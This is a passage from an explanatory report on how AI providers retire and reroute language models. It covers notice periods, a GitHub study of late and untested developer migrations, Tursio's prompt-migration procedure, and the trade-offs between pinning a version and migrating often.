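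Anthropic's notices have also become shorter. An older version of its *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice, and Anthropic gave that much for the retirements it announced in January and June 2025. Every notice since December 2025 has been 60 to 62 days. Anthropic also publishes a date before which it does not expect to retire each active model. For Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, that date is 16 April 2027.

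None of this is a full promise that behaviour will stay the same. tianpan.co's *API Design for AI-Powered Endpoints* (2026) calls the date in a Claude identifier "the stability guarantee", but Anthropic's identifiers have had no date since Opus 4.6. Anthropic also defines a "legacy" model as one that no longer receives updates, which leaves open whether active models do.

OpenAI promises to record changes to its API in a change log. But it counts changes in how a prompt works from one version to the next as backwards-compatible, according to a copy of its documentation at Apidog. So the log may include a new version but omit the difference that matters to a particular customer. OpenAI recommends pinning a version and testing the application.

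These dates also depend on where the customer buys access. Anthropic's dates don't apply to Amazon Bedrock, which sets its own. Microsoft's *Model retirements* gives generally available models a retirement date 18 months after launch. A customer asked in the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* after finding "No shutdown date announced" on one Google page and 20 October 2026 on another.

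### When the old name leads to a new model

Google made gemini-3.7-flash generally available on 13 August 2026, with no shutdown date announced (Tech Dev Notes, 2026). Eight weeks later, on 8 October, Google announced in its change log that it now sent requests for that model to gemini-3.8-flash, and requests for gemini-3.5-flash, released in May, to gemini-3.6-flash. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* lists two more cases. Google began sending requests for gemini-2.5-pro to gemini-3.8-flash on 1 December, and it will replace gemini-4-argon with gemini-4-carbon on 15 December, nine weeks after Argon became generally available.

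Rerouting usually keeps an application running, which most customers will prefer to an outage. But it is worse than an outage for anyone relying on hypotheses about the old version's behaviour, because without an error message they may not notice that the version has gone.

How much this matters depends on the two models. Replacing Gemini 3.7 Flash with 3.8 Flash caused few new errors in Yu and colleagues' study of search grading. Moving from 2.5 Pro to 3.8 Flash crosses several generations and switches product lines, so behaviour could easily change more. On Google's cloud platform, by contrast, requests for a retired model typically return an error, according to Google Cloud's *Model versions*.

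### When open-source applications migrate

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied what developers do when a provider retires a model their application uses. Kim searched GitHub for commits (saved changes to a program, each with a short message describing it) using the names of retired models combined with words such as "migrate". The searches found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects from 2024 to September 2026. Software then selected the 5,139 commits whose messages seemed to describe a move away from a model or service on the official retirement lists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. To study timing, Kim used the 3,933 of these that concerned retirements that had already taken effect.

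Two graduate researchers independently labelled 300 of the matched commits by hand and agreed closely on most questions. They judged only 62% of the commits to be genuine migrations. Others just updated a list of available models, moved an application to the model instead of away from it, or had nothing to do with migration.

Kim estimates that 82% of migrations came after the retirement date, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%. The share in the raw data was 72%, but Kim corrected it separately for each provider because false matches were more common before the date than after it. To see how the correction works, suppose 28 of 100 matched commits came before the date and 72 after it. If 45% of the early ones and 80% of the late ones were genuine, there would be about 13 genuine early migrations and 58 genuine late ones, so 82% of the genuine migrations would be late. In the uncorrected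 data, the median migration came 39 days after retirement.

Kim writes in the abstract that these late migrations came after the application had started failing, but the hand-checked labels don't support this for most of them. Of the genuine late migrations, 40% were repairs to a working product, 45% were planned changes with no mention of a fault, and 14% tidied up lists of models. If 82% of migrations were late and 40% of those were repairs, about a third of all migrations were repairs made after retirement. This estimate is rough because the hand-checked sample contained equal numbers of commits for each provider.

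Some applications were probably not in use on the retirement date, and others may have stopped using the model earlier and cleaned up their code later. Requests to a retired model don't always fail, either. Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which is on Kim's list, on 9 March 2026, but redirected its name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. But some developers may have repaired a fault without mentioning it in the message, so the 40% could be too low.

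In about 8% of the genuine migrations, the application's error handling had hidden failures by turning the provider's error message into an apology, an empty result or a made-up answer. One application that identified dog breeds always answered "Golden Retriever", even though no model was responding. Its users could reasonably have concluded that the model had become biased towards golden retrievers.

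### Whether longer notice helps

After the correction for false matches, the late share was 89% for Anthropic's retirements, 66% for OpenAI's and 64% for Google's. The table shows uncorrected figures for some individual retirements.

| Model or service | Notice (days) | Commits | After retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 218 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 750 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 53 | 98% |
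| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 85 | 59% |
| GPT-4 Vision preview | 183 | 113 | 97% |
| OpenAI's Assistants API | 365 | 217 | 14% |

To estimate the relationship, Kim fitted a statistical model to the OpenAI and Anthropic commits. If the notice changes from $n_1$ days to $n_2$, the odds that a migration comes late change by

$$\frac{\text{odds}_2}{\text{odds}_1}=\left(\frac{n_2}{n_1}\right)^{-1.36}.$$

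If 89% are late, the odds of being late are about 8 to 1. Doubling the notice would lower those odds to about 3 to 1, which means 76% would be late.

The evidence that longer notice causes earlier migration is weaker than this formula suggests, because much of the pattern depends on the Assistants API. Moving away from it meant rewriting code, which may have made developers plan ahead. Across the other 11 OpenAI and Anthropic retirements in Kim's list, the correlation between notice and late share is only about −0.3, which could easily be chance ($p\approx 0.35$).

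The Assistants API had also been closed for only about a month when Kim collected the data. Across all the retirements, 27% of late migrations came within a month of the shutdown. If the Assistants API follows the same pattern, its late share will eventually rise from 14% to about 37%. That would still be the lowest in the table, so a year's notice probably helped, but less than the 14% implies.

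Developers may not act on a retirement date that the provider treats as provisional. Google postponed the retirement of Gemini 2.0 Flash from March to June 2026. Developers moved away from it at a rate of 23 to 29 commits a week from February to July, with no rush before either date. After three Claude models were retired, by contrast, commits in the following week were 25 times the earlier weekly level.

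### Renaming the model without retesting it

In 94% of the migrations, developers edited the program's source code, usually because it contained the model's name. In 26%, they had to change the name in three or more files. The true shares are probably lower, because an application that reads the model's name from a private settings file can migrate without a public commit.

Kim recommends keeping the model name in one place outside the code, which makes the change easier but doesn't show whether the new model behaves like the old one. Only 4.5% of the matched commit messages mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, and 11% of the commits added a line that checks a result. Developers can run tests without mentioning them, so the share that tested is probably higher. But only 8% changed a prompt, even though the best prompt can differ between versions. Many of these projects may have carried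 their assumptions over to the new model without checking them.

Changing the model name isn't always enough to get an application working again. For example, Claude 4.7 and later models return an error if a request sets a non-default temperature. A developer who used a temperature of zero to make answers less variable also loses that control, and has to measure the new model's variation without it.

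Projects with fine-tuned models added the most lines, with a median of 693, compared with six for projects that used only prompts. OpenAI retires a fine-tuned model together with its base model. It will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs through its self-service platform on 6 January 2027, eight days before the GPT-4o versions retire, so a customer who waits until the last week won't be able to train a replacement there.

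Projects did not migrate on time noticeably more often with experience. Among 85 projects that went through two or more retirements, 73% of migrations were late both the first time and on later occasions, though the median delay fell from 45 days to 22. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate improvement.

These results describe public projects whose developers named the retired model in a commit message. Abandoned applications that never migrated are mostly missing, as are private companies, which may have more money at stake and better tests. GitHub's search also returned only some of the commits from busy months. The study is good evidence that late, untested migrations are common in open-source software, but it doesn't show how often businesses break their products this way.

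### A planned migration at Tursio

Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe in *Prompt Migration* how their company, Tursio, moved its product between models. The product turns plain-English questions into database queries, using an average of 33 language model calls per question. Tursio built it on GPT-4-32k in 2023, then moved to GPT-4.5-preview after OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would retire GPT-4-32k. In April 2025, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would retire GPT-4.5-preview too, and Tursio moved to GPT-4.1.

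With the original prompts, GPT-4-32k passed all of Tursio's regression tests, GPT-4.1 passed 98% and GPT-4.5-preview 97.3%. Even these small losses blocked the company's release process. Both newer models sometimes invented column names or misread a column called TIMES_LATE as a time. GPT-4.1 also followed instructions more literally. When a user asked for a trend "over time", GPT-4 sorted the results by date without being told to, but GPT-4.1 often needed an explicit instruction. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added messages that Tursio's software couldn't read.

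Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the prompts with explicit rules and examples, and some grew from a few lines to a page. GPT-4.1 then passed all the regression tests. To prepare for later migrations, they also built a testbed of 110 questions based on hundreds of real workloads. It ranges from simple queries to questions that leave part of the request unstated, and it includes cases that had failed before. Their procedure has five steps:

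1. Run the testbed on the new model and note which tasks fail.
2. Rewrite the prompts for those tasks.
3. Use the provider's prompting guide to see what the new model needs.
4. Rerun the testbed, and keep revising until every question passes.
5. Run the regression tests for the current product. If any fail, add similar cases to the testbed and start again.

The separate regression tests matter because a team that revises its prompts until 110 questions pass may end up with prompts that suit those questions in particular. Even if the questions were a random sample and nobody had tuned the prompts to them, 110 passes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2.7%. A team could get a fairer estimate by keeping some questions back until the end.

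Tripathi and colleagues report that their first migration took "a couple of months" and that the procedure reduces this to a couple of weeks. This is one company's experience, and the paper doesn't explain how the time was measured. Some of the time saved may have come from practice, or from already having prompts in the explicit style that newer models need. Two weeks fits within Anthropic's 60 days' notice, but it could use up all the notice given for a preview model. Tursio's second migration might have come later if the company had not chosen a preview model. OpenAI now advises against using previews for important products unless the customer can move quickly.

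### Pinning or migrating often

A customer can stay on a pinned version until shortly before it retires, or move to each new version as it comes out. Pinning requires much less testing. In the earlier example, the clerk needed 1,160 messages to test forty hypotheses about occasional faults. She would run about 7,500 test messages a year if she moved to a new version every eight weeks, but only about 1,000 if each pinned version lasted 14 months. Xu and Wu's results on the olympiad problems suggest that skipping versions can also mean fewer findings to revise.

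But a customer who stays pinned misses improvements and may also get a less dependable service. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* advised customers to move to active models for the best support and reliability. Prompts can also become more closely adapted to the old model over time. Ted Sanders of OpenAI said that no update can avoid making some prompts work worse, and that prompts tuned to an older model's quirks are especially at risk (quoted in Willison, 2025). When the pinned version is retired, the customer has to recheck everything learned over a year or more, and may have only 60 days to do it.

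Frequent migration spreads that work out and makes it easier to tell which update caused a change, but it leaves people little time to use what they learn before the next version arrives. A customer who discovers rare faults slowly may not learn much in eight weeks.

A compromise is to keep using the pinned version but run the stored tests on each new release. The clerk would learn early whether a successor misreads dates, while she could still query both models. She could switch when a new version is clearly better or when the old one has a few months left. This takes about as much testing as frequent migration, but she only changes her working methods when she switches. The compromise doesn't work if Google reroutes a stable model before she has compared it with its replacement, so she should save the old version's answers as soon as she starts using it.

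Sometimes testing shows that no good replacement exists. In the forum thread *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, one developer wrote that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the only model that handled one task reliably. By the developer's account, Gemini 3 Flash made things up 90% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 was too expensive. Testing early would have given the developer more time to look for another provider or redesign the task. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep it indefinitely, but has to pay for the hardware and do the maintenance.

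The clerk also has to find out that a retirement is coming. Providers email the account that uses the model, but Kim found that this warning can fail to reach the right person if the account belongs to a contractor. If a contractor set up the shop's booking form, the clerk might never see the email. Several developers learned of a retirement only when their requests began to fail. OpenAI now includes the shutdown date in the model information its API returns, so a small program could check it every week and alert the clerk directly.
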